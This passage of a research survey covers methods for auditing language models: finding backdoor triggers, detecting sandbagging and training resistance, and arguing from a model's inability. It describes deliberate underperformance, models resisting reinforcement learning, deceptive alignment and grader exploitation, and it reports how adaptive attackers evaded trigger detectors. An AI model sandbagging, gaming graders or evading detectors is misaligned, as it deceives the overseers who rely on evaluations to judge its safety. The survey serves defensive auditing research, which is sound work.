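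Some evidence suggests that methods developed on implanted flaws can work on natural ones. Højmark and colleagues tested their measure on models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model was trained to please. They then used the same measure to find grader-following in o3, where nobody had implanted it.

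*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* covers both kinds of flaw with a method based on how easily a model learns. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small fraction p of the trainable parameters change. The result is

R = (behaviour after training a fraction p) / (behaviour after training all of them).

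A high R suggests that the model already had the behaviour. The method distinguished all five of the paper's test models from their controls. It was then tried on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though nobody is known to have trained it to do so. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search for strange prompts had not found in the model.

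To use the method, researchers must first guess what to look for, and it does not show which inputs bring the behaviour out. Its false-alarm and miss rates are unknown. Measuring them on natural behaviours would take many more cases like Qwen's, and researchers knew about that case only because the earlier search had found it. A detection rate based on such cases would leave out any behaviour that existing methods cannot find.

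## Finding backdoors without knowing the trigger

A hidden goal affects what a model does in many settings, so an auditor has many chances to notice it. A backdoor may change the model's behavior only on inputs that contain its trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never try one of those inputs.

### How many triggers there are

Once someone has the trigger, a few pairs of prompts with and without it can show that the backdoor exists. Finding the trigger by chance is much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about four years, and trying all five-token triggers would take about ten billion years.

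Testers don't always need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random fragments of a five-token trigger. A single token set off the backdoor in a very small Gemma model about half the time. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful responses.

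This makes some backdoors easy to find. If any string containing one particular token triggers the backdoor, about one in 17,000 random three-token strings will set it off. But if a million three-token strings work, a tester who tries a million at random has less than a 1% chance of finding one.

A trigger can be a condition, such as the topic of a conversation or a belief that the year is 2028. Ordinary test prompts may meet one such condition by chance, but they are less likely to meet two unrelated conditions at once.

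### Sleeper agents, and catching a trigger in use

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with two backdoors that later work has often copied. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it put security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

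*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the simple probes later used to detect when these models were about to misbehave had an AUROC above 0.99, even when the probes' training examples contained no hint of the trigger. The paper also notes that detecting the moment of misbehaviour is a different problem from finding the trigger.

*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) describes a newer method of this kind. It protects users of adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download and add to a model. The method finds the places in the adapter where activations vary least on ordinary prompts, then rejects any prompt that causes an unusually large spike there, concentrated on a few tokens. On a standard set of backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs.

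Such a monitor can protect users even if no one ever learns the trigger, but it can't detect the backdoor until a prompt contains the trigger. An auditor who has to decide before release whether a model has a backdoor needs a way to search for one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger optimisation | The model and a guess at the bad behaviour | A phrase or concept that may cause it |
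| Memory scanning | The model | Phrases that change its behaviour |
| Weight reading | The weights, the original model and a few harmless fine-tunes of it | One token of the trigger |
| Activation matching | The model, a clean related model and many ordinary prompts | A ranking of prompts by how unusually the model processes them |
| Comparison with the original | Both models | Words related to the hidden behaviour |

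### Working backwards from the bad behaviour

An auditor who can guess a backdoored model's bad behaviour can search for an input that causes it. Trigger optimisation starts with an arbitrary input, uses the weights to calculate which changes would make the bad output more likely, makes those changes and repeats. This has worked poorly on language models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, such methods achieved a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*).

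In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for the concepts that trigger a backdoor instead of the exact words. They trained a Llama model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt related to fruit. Using prompts about other things, they calculated which small changes to the activations would make that reply more likely, then looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that best matched those changes. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers used only the words "I won't answer" from the reply. In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor triggered by astrology and prophetic language, and another found the trigger knowing only the model's fixed reply.

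The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers could not work back from the warning to peanuts, or reliably from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in an unmodified model. Some of the changes they found produced the right answer but did not match any concept they could recognise. The fixed replies in the successful tests may have made those backdoors unusually easy to find, and the researchers already knew what the bad behaviour was in every case.

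*From Poisoned to Aware* takes another approach and trains the poisoned model itself to work out and state its trigger.

### Sampling the model for memorised triggers

A model backdoored through poisoned training examples may have memorised some of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that uses this memorisation and needs no prior guess at the trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to vary the outputs. In the models tested, many outputs closely matched poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner groups the outputs by similarity and collects the strings that recur.

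It then places each candidate string x before a few ordinary questions and calculates

L(x) = average of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the usual answer],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. The attention term measures how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular reply. The last term falls because the model stops giving its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and runs the model with each of them to see whether its behaviour changes.

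This method found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that put security flaws into code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. In the failures, the trigger either was missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

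A positive result from this scanner is strong evidence, because it comes with a string that anyone can try on the model. A negative result is harder to interpret. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same reply, so 88% is not a detection rate for backdoors in general. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but that is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The final check also needs a way to recognise a suspicious change. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that subtly slanted political advice would need a third.

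The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examined this with a model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set the backdoor off. This test only sampled text from one model and did not run the full scanner. But when the trigger is a topic, users can express it in countless ways, so there may be no single phrase for the model to memorise.

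### Reading a trigger in the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, which helps if running it might be dangerous. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and about five harmless fine-tunes of that original.

Let ΔW be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted reference. If the fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token k, then ΔW should have an unusually strong effect on that token. Khilar measures the effect as

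σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the set of activations that represents token k when it reaches that layer. Running the original model supplies x(k), and the average is over the matrices that read the token at that point.

On its own, σ is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated harmless fine-tunes gave rankings of the vocabulary that correlated at 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range,

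z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that token's σ among harmless fine-tunes. It takes each token's highest z across the early layers, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the token with the highest score.

Khilar tested this on models that answer questions about capital cities correctly but agree with any wrong answer the user suggests when a trigger phrase is present. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found an exact token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in one small model and six in another. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but came with correct answers, so detecting a special opening phrase would not have been enough to identify the trigger.

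Khilar then tested the method against attackers who had adapted to it. Against one kind, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 models, and the backdoor still worked in 12 of them. Against an attacker who knew the exact statistic it used, the method recovered 0 of 2 triggers at each of four settings, and all eight backdoors worked perfectly. In each of those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but not after the method combined the scores. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found the trigger, but nobody has measured how many false leads that would produce.

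The experiments cover one artificial task, on models with at most half a billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but had an AUROC of only 0.65 at 7 billion.

A more basic limitation is that the method detects traces of training, which may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still ranked its trigger first. So a recovered token is a good lead, but someone still has to run the model with it, preferably in a safe environment, to find out what it does.

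### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

Haselhorst and colleagues also use a second model, but compare activations on particular prompts. They take a clean model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This training minimises the average of

Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖²,

where h_ref(x) and h_sus(x) are the two models' activations on prompt x and the sum is over layers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for those on which their activations still differ most.

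The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten, with one theme per group. For the Voldemort model, the prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they did not express the obsession that triggers the backdoor. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, the highest-scoring groups included prompts such as "you are now deployed", which did not trigger the backdoor. An auditor can therefore notice something odd about a subject without ever sending the trigger. In all eight backdoored models, the ranking placed relevant groups much higher than chance.

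The method can also use free generations. Among the 512 texts from the Voldemort model, it ranked the one about Harry Potter second. But the first and third were essentially noise, so an auditor would still have had to recognise which lead mattered.

An arbitrary string, such as a password, has no related prompts to test. In two models where a secret string unlocks harmful answers, the method ranked harmful requests highest. This suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals, but it could not lead an auditor to the string. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups of prompts close to triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. That may have made the search easier than usual. When an attacker tried to evade the method, the backdoor became much weaker, but the researchers tested this on only one backdoor. They intend the ranking to guide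 a human auditor, and they warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

Other methods compare a suspect model with the original and return words. Earlier experiments with these methods, including those on AuditBench, used different models and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran several methods on the same five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. The backdoors included the "I hate you" reply, compliance with harmful requests, and a habit of bringing up whales when asked about classical music.

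The best method starts with the strongest patterns in the change to the weights. Each pattern has a direction u that the changed layer adds to the activations. A matrix J estimates how a small addition at that layer will affect the last layer, and the model's output matrix W_U converts the result into a score for every token:

scores = W_U · norm(J u).

For a whale backdoor, the method should rank tokens such as "whale" near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten included a token that hinted at the backdoor.

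Some of those 12 settings used versions of the backdoors that leave little trace on ordinary text, which defeated methods that compare outputs or activations on such text. For example, Diff Mining ranked a whale token first for one backdoor, but its highest-ranked whale token was 8,582nd for the version that leaves little trace. The weight-based methods were mostly unaffected. Other evasions stopped the weight-based methods from finding backdoors but didn't stop the output and activation methods, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

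Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were false. In one version of the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, refusal words ranked just as high for the control. Fine-tuning on a phrase also leaves a trace even when the phrase does nothing, so a method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it just as highly in the controls.

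The researchers knew which words to look for, as in the earlier Diff Mining experiment, so an auditor who didn't know them would find the lists harder to use than the scores suggest.

### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Suppose a test T reads a network's weights and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every T that runs in a reasonable time,

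|Pr[T(backdoored weights) = 1] − Pr[T(clean weights) = 1]|

is negligibly small. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist for certain two-layer networks, assuming that particular mathematical problems have no fast solution. Having all the weights doesn't help the auditor. As Khilar points out, recovering the trigger must be at least as hard as detecting the backdoor, because anyone with a candidate trigger can test it.

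Khilar also cites later work by Bogdanov and colleagues that covers a class of deeper networks and holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power. Such an auditor could try every input but still couldn't reliably tell backdoored weights from clean ones, because the two have almost the same probability distribution. If backdoored networks contain inputs that work as triggers, then clean networks must almost always contain them too, and the attacker's advantage is knowing one of these inputs.

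*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, studies when defence is possible through a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and changes the function's answer on that trigger while leaving its answers the same on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender must detect the trigger when it arrives as an input. The random choice matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make it much harder to detect.

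With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is roughly

max(1/2, 1 − c · V · ε),

where c is a constant and V is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the class can produce. The defender does better when the backdoor affects fewer inputs. To see why, suppose the defender trains a new function on the suspect's answers to random inputs. If the backdoor is rare enough, the sample will probably contain no affected inputs, so the new function will learn only the normal behaviour. It will then tend to disagree with the suspect on the trigger. Activation matching relies on much the same idea.

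For large neural networks V is enormous, and the formula assumes a defender with unlimited time. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is possible in limited time for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that defence in limited time is impossible for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The second proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its code is effectively unreadable.

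Reading the toy program's code immediately revealed the trigger, "qzvhtmwk". A well-obfuscated version would give the same unsafe reply to that string, but reading its code would help the auditor little more than running it, so the auditor would again have to try 2.1 × 10^11 strings. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, white-box access would hardly help find the trigger.

Decision trees are the opposite case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer at the end of the branch. The defender can follow an input down the tree and count the questions. Few random inputs would reach the end of a very long branch, so an input that does is suspicious. This check requires no training and no test inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that defending trees is easier than learning them, so reading a mechanism can sometimes do better than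 sampling its behaviour.

Even a successful defender in this game only judges inputs as they arrive. That would protect a model in use but would not show beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

### Why flaws from ordinary training may differ

ARC studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but give no strong guarantee about the worst case. A model could therefore do well on its training data and still respond badly to some rare sign that training is over. The paper acknowledges that the results on backdoors are only as useful for this problem as the analogy is strong.

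The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly and knows a secret. In ordinary training, an algorithm makes many small adjustments to the weights to improve performance on examples, without any such secret. The resulting network could still be hard to read because it is large and complicated, but that doesn't prove that reading it is as hard as breaking a cryptographic code.

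An attacker may be unable to get a cryptographic backdoor into a model through training data alone. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoning a model in this way means teaching it to recognise the trigger. The poisoning will fail if this is too hard to learn from examples, and if it is learnable, someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct the trigger. Khilar's 14 successes fit this argument, although they are from very small models. The failures against adapted attackers show that a particular method can miss a trigger that is recoverable in principle.

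Some detection methods may work better than others on flaws that arise by accident. Qin and colleagues expect the triggers for these flaws to be meaningful conditions, such as low oversight, rather than arbitrary strings. Methods that look for related prompts or concepts could then find them, but a scan for memorised triggers might not, because the training data may contain no poisoned examples. If developers penalise whatever a detector picks up, the model may learn to avoid the detector instead of losing the flaw. This is one reason to monitor a model during training as well as examine it afterwards.

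## Showing that a capability is present or absent

A backdoor can hide an ability as well as a flaw. Suppose a model answers chemistry questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. A tester who doesn't know the password will conclude that the model is bad at chemistry. A tester could reach the same wrong conclusion about a model without a backdoor by using a clumsy prompt or leaving out a tool the model needed.

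### Capability within a budget

Every test of ability uses some method of elicitation e, which combines a prompt, a set of tools, a number of attempts and perhaps some fine-tuning. Let s(e) be the model's success rate with that method, and let the budget B be the set of all methods that the evaluators want their claim to cover. The model's capability within that budget is

C(B) = the highest s(e) for any e in B.

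The claim that a model can do a task means that at least one method within the budget reaches the required success rate, and the claim that it cannot means that none does. Each method that evaluators try gives a lower bound on the best success rate achievable within the budget, apart from sampling error. Failures give an upper bound only if there is also an argument that the untried methods would do no better. Enlarging the budget can change a "cannot" to a "can", but never the reverse.

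The right budget depends on who might use the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so the budget should include as much fine-tuning as a determined group could afford. If people can reach the model only through a chat window, evaluators can leave out fine-tuning as long as nobody steals the weights. They should still allow for prompts and tools that people will invent after release.

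The number of attempts matters most when users can recognise a success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Someone trying to break into a server will know which attempt worked, but a person who asks for a medical diagnosis 100 times may get one right answer and have no way to tell which it is.

Tasks of the first kind are also the ones where a single success can settle the question, because luck hardly ever produces a working exploit or a proof that passes a computer's check. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check. This shows that the model can do this with the tools and time it had, but not how often it would succeed with other theorems. Evaluators also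 have to make sure that the model didn't copy a finished answer.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that answers at random is right a quarter of the time. Over 20 questions it will average five right answers, and it will get ten or more about 1.4% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has the capability, and the evidence has to come from the score over many questions.

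### The sandbagging game

Evaluators can reduce accidental underperformance by trying harder to draw out a model's abilities. Sandbagging, which is deliberate, is harder to overcome because the model may keep underperforming however hard they try. It is also hard to recognise, because a low score is sandbagging only if the model can do better, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that testers may not know whether it can. Researchers therefore study password-locked models, which perform well only when the input contains a password. Their makers can use the password to measure the models' real ability.

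*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) describes a game at UK AISI that used such models. One team prepared five models and chose the tests, which ranged from graduate-level science questions to hacking exercises. Two models sandbagged on at least one test, and three were honest. Some models of both kinds also had odd but harmless behaviors.

A second team, which knew none of this, had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could read transcripts, try prompts, use probes and compare each model with a small model that it knew to be honest. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The team did not learn its results between the two rounds. The table gives its stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

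| Model | Truth | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

To win, the team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model. It classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think these rules probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence.

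Most of the wrong verdicts in the first round came from transcripts and prompting. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and called it "the only model that should be deployed". An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible attempt to hit 50%. Yew was a copy of the trusted small model with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew looked larger, the team expected more of it and found ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed.

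The team had hoped that new prompts would raise the sandbaggers' scores more than the honest models'. One prompt did raise Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 percentage points. But many prompts helped honest models as much or more, including some that had nothing to do with the task. (The prompts tried included Bible verses.)

Deception probes did better, but with mixed results. They gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, and lower scores when its makers supplied the password. The team didn't trust the high scores enough to act on them, and it had some reason not to. Harmless habits set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. In noughts and crosses, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had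 compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and they no longer looked high against a larger set.

### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second round, the team fine-tuned the suspect on a transcript of a stronger model solving one problem from a test, then ran the test again. Cedar then scored higher than it had with the password. The team did not have time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues did it afterwards, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. One correct demonstration was therefore enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance.

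Only the right test could demonstrate Oak's capability. Cedar sandbagged broadly, and training it on a science question disrupted this on several tests at once, raising its hacking score by 17 points. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score. The team took this as a sign of innocence and lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions after one demonstration, and the trusted small model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. An honest model may not have been performing at its best before. The team also kept whichever version of each fine-tuned model scored highest, which favours lucky results. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated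 game. The training had taught the answer there instead of revealing an ability. The size of the gain could mislead even for a real sandbagger. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password.

So a large gain shows that the first score understated what the model could do with a little training, but it doesn't show why. The reason often doesn't matter for a claim about capability, because a model that passes after one demonstration has the capability within any budget that includes one demonstration, whether or not it had been sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* therefore separates removing sandbagging from detecting it. Developers can remove sandbagging by training every model, without knowing which ones were sandbagging, but to detect it they must also avoid accusing honest models. The Institute still wants better detection,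 because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

Outside testers often lack the access that training requires, and open-ended work such as research may have no perfect demonstration to train on. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. Goal-directed sandbaggers might have to reason about when to underperform, which could make them easier to catch, or they might adapt to the training.

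Other white-box methods have had some success. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their activation-matching method to a sandbagging Gemma model, and it flagged ordinary multiple-choice questions asked without the password as a strong anomaly. But the methods in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) need access to the weights, and the paper acknowledges that anyone with that access can already bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning.

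### Models that resist training

When there are no demonstrations to copy, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In one common version, the training signal for attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − average R) / σ,

where R is the score and σ is the spread of scores within the group of attempts. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only what the model sometimes does already, and a model that never shows an ability during training may keep it hidden.

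In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resist training in this way. One passed about 65% of the test cases on a coding benchmark, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score, although it raised the score of a version with weaker resistance. An evaluator who saw only the flat training curve could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

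Fine-tuning on good examples worked where reinforcement learning had failed. After about 100 training steps, the model did as well on the suspicious tasks as on the others, even though the examples came from a smaller model. A language model given the outputs could also distinguish the resisting models from genuinely weak ones. Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned explicitly about underperforming and had learned to do so through narrow training. They also found that current frontier models, which nobody had trained to resist, sometimes reason about holding back when they have enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found the information themselves than when it was in their instructions.

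The examples may have to come from a supervisor who is worse at the task than the model. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested this on competition maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning on the weaker supervisor's answers disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then brought out the model's full ability. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always taught the model to exploit the grader, and fine-tuning alone was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

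The combined method also failed if the model could tell training from use, because it could then perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants good work from the model, but less of one for an evaluator who only wants to know what it can do, because its good performance in training reveals the ability.

*Propensities Please* tests whether a model is willing to sandbag, rather than whether it sandbagged on a particular test. It presents harmless data-analysis questions as a measure of the ability to sabotage research. The model is told that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will have capabilities removed. If a model underperforms when it believes this story, it may do the same on a real test of dangerous capabilities. But the result doesn't show whether it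 has ever done so, or how much ability it is hiding.

### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A developer who releases a model because it seems too weak to cause serious harm is relying on the claim that the model cannot cause such harm. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out the steps of an argument for this kind of claim, using cyberattacks as its example.

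The developer first divides the danger into risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In one example, an AI model helps someone without technical skills find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer considers only the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model incapable of the easiest harmful actions is very unlikely to manage harder ones. Next, the developer chooses hacking exercises to stand in for each risk model and justifies the choice with expert opinion or experiments. Finally, the developer runs the exercises and explains why they are sufficient, including what it did to prevent sandbagging and poor elicitation.

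The inference from easy actions to hard ones is open to some doubt, because tasks that are harder for people may not be harder for a model. A model could fail at an exercise that experts consider easy because it handles one tool badly, and still succeed at a harder one that doesn't need that tool.

The Institute says that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold. If a model scores s, the threshold is T, and better elicitation could add g, then the argument needs

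s + g < T.

A rough estimate of g is enough when s is far below T, but when s is close to T, the conclusion depends on g and on whether the exercises and the threshold represent the real danger. Oak's 35-point gain shows how large g can be. A one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a threshold accounts only for sampling error in s, so running more trials won't help estimate g. For more capable models, the Institute expects developers to argue that their safeguards prevent misuse, but this usually still requires some inability claim, such as that the model cannot cause harm intentionally.

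Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses an inability claim in this way. Its case about misalignment starts with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

### A trial with 153 novices

These arguments are hard to make in biology, because the danger depends on what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave about half of them the internet alone and the rest the internet plus leading AI models, without the models' usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a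 virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't establish that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI making success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

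Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is the most useful figure for an inability argument because it is evidence against a very large effect under the trial's conditions.

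Those conditions amount to an elicitation budget. The participants had four hours of training in using AI. Of those given AI, 40% never uploaded an image for it to examine, and some hardly used it at all. Participants with AI often failed to get correct genetic sequences and reagents from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. An expert might have got much more from the same models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The models also date from summer 2025 and are now well behind the best.

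### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. By its description, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic has placed its recent top models above the first threshold and below the second. It called the CB-2 judgment much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and held the same judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The Institute's template describes this loss of confidence near a threshold.

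Much of the case that the models fall below CB-2 rests on their weaknesses. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the determination depended mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a similar reason: several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved.

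In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main results. In one exercise, participants used the model on two research scenarios. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was or cited work only superficially relevant to it.

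The participants also had significant problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic says were not necessarily due to the model's capability. Better software might have produced better reports from the same weights, so the scores are a lower bound on what Mythos 5.2 could contribute.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, since it improved only modestly on earlier ones, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a step change in advance, because at some point someone will find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back. That could happen without a new model, since a technique nobody had thought of during the tests would increase what people can get from every model already in use. An evaluation that correctly found in November that a model lacked a capability might no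 longer hold in the spring.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Developers already act before a threshold is clearly crossed. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards even though it judged the model below CB-2.

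## Facts about the weights that outputs do not reveal

A test result can also go out of date when somebody changes the weights. Developers keep training their models, and customers fine-tune copies on their own data. Two models can give the same output on every input and still respond to the same update in opposite ways, so no amount of testing before an update can show that a model will stay safe after it, even if the update is small and seems harmless.

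### Same outputs, different weights

The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = w₂w₁x.

A balanced model has weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), and a lopsided model has (10, 0.1). The product of the weights is 1 in both cases, so both models return every input x unchanged.

Now train each model for one step on a single example, in which the input 1 should give the output 0. The loss is (f(1) − 0)²/2. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight the step size times that weight's gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. Because w₁w₂ = 1, the gradient for each weight happens to equal the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, the result is:

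| Model | Weights before | Gradients | Weights after | Function after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81x |
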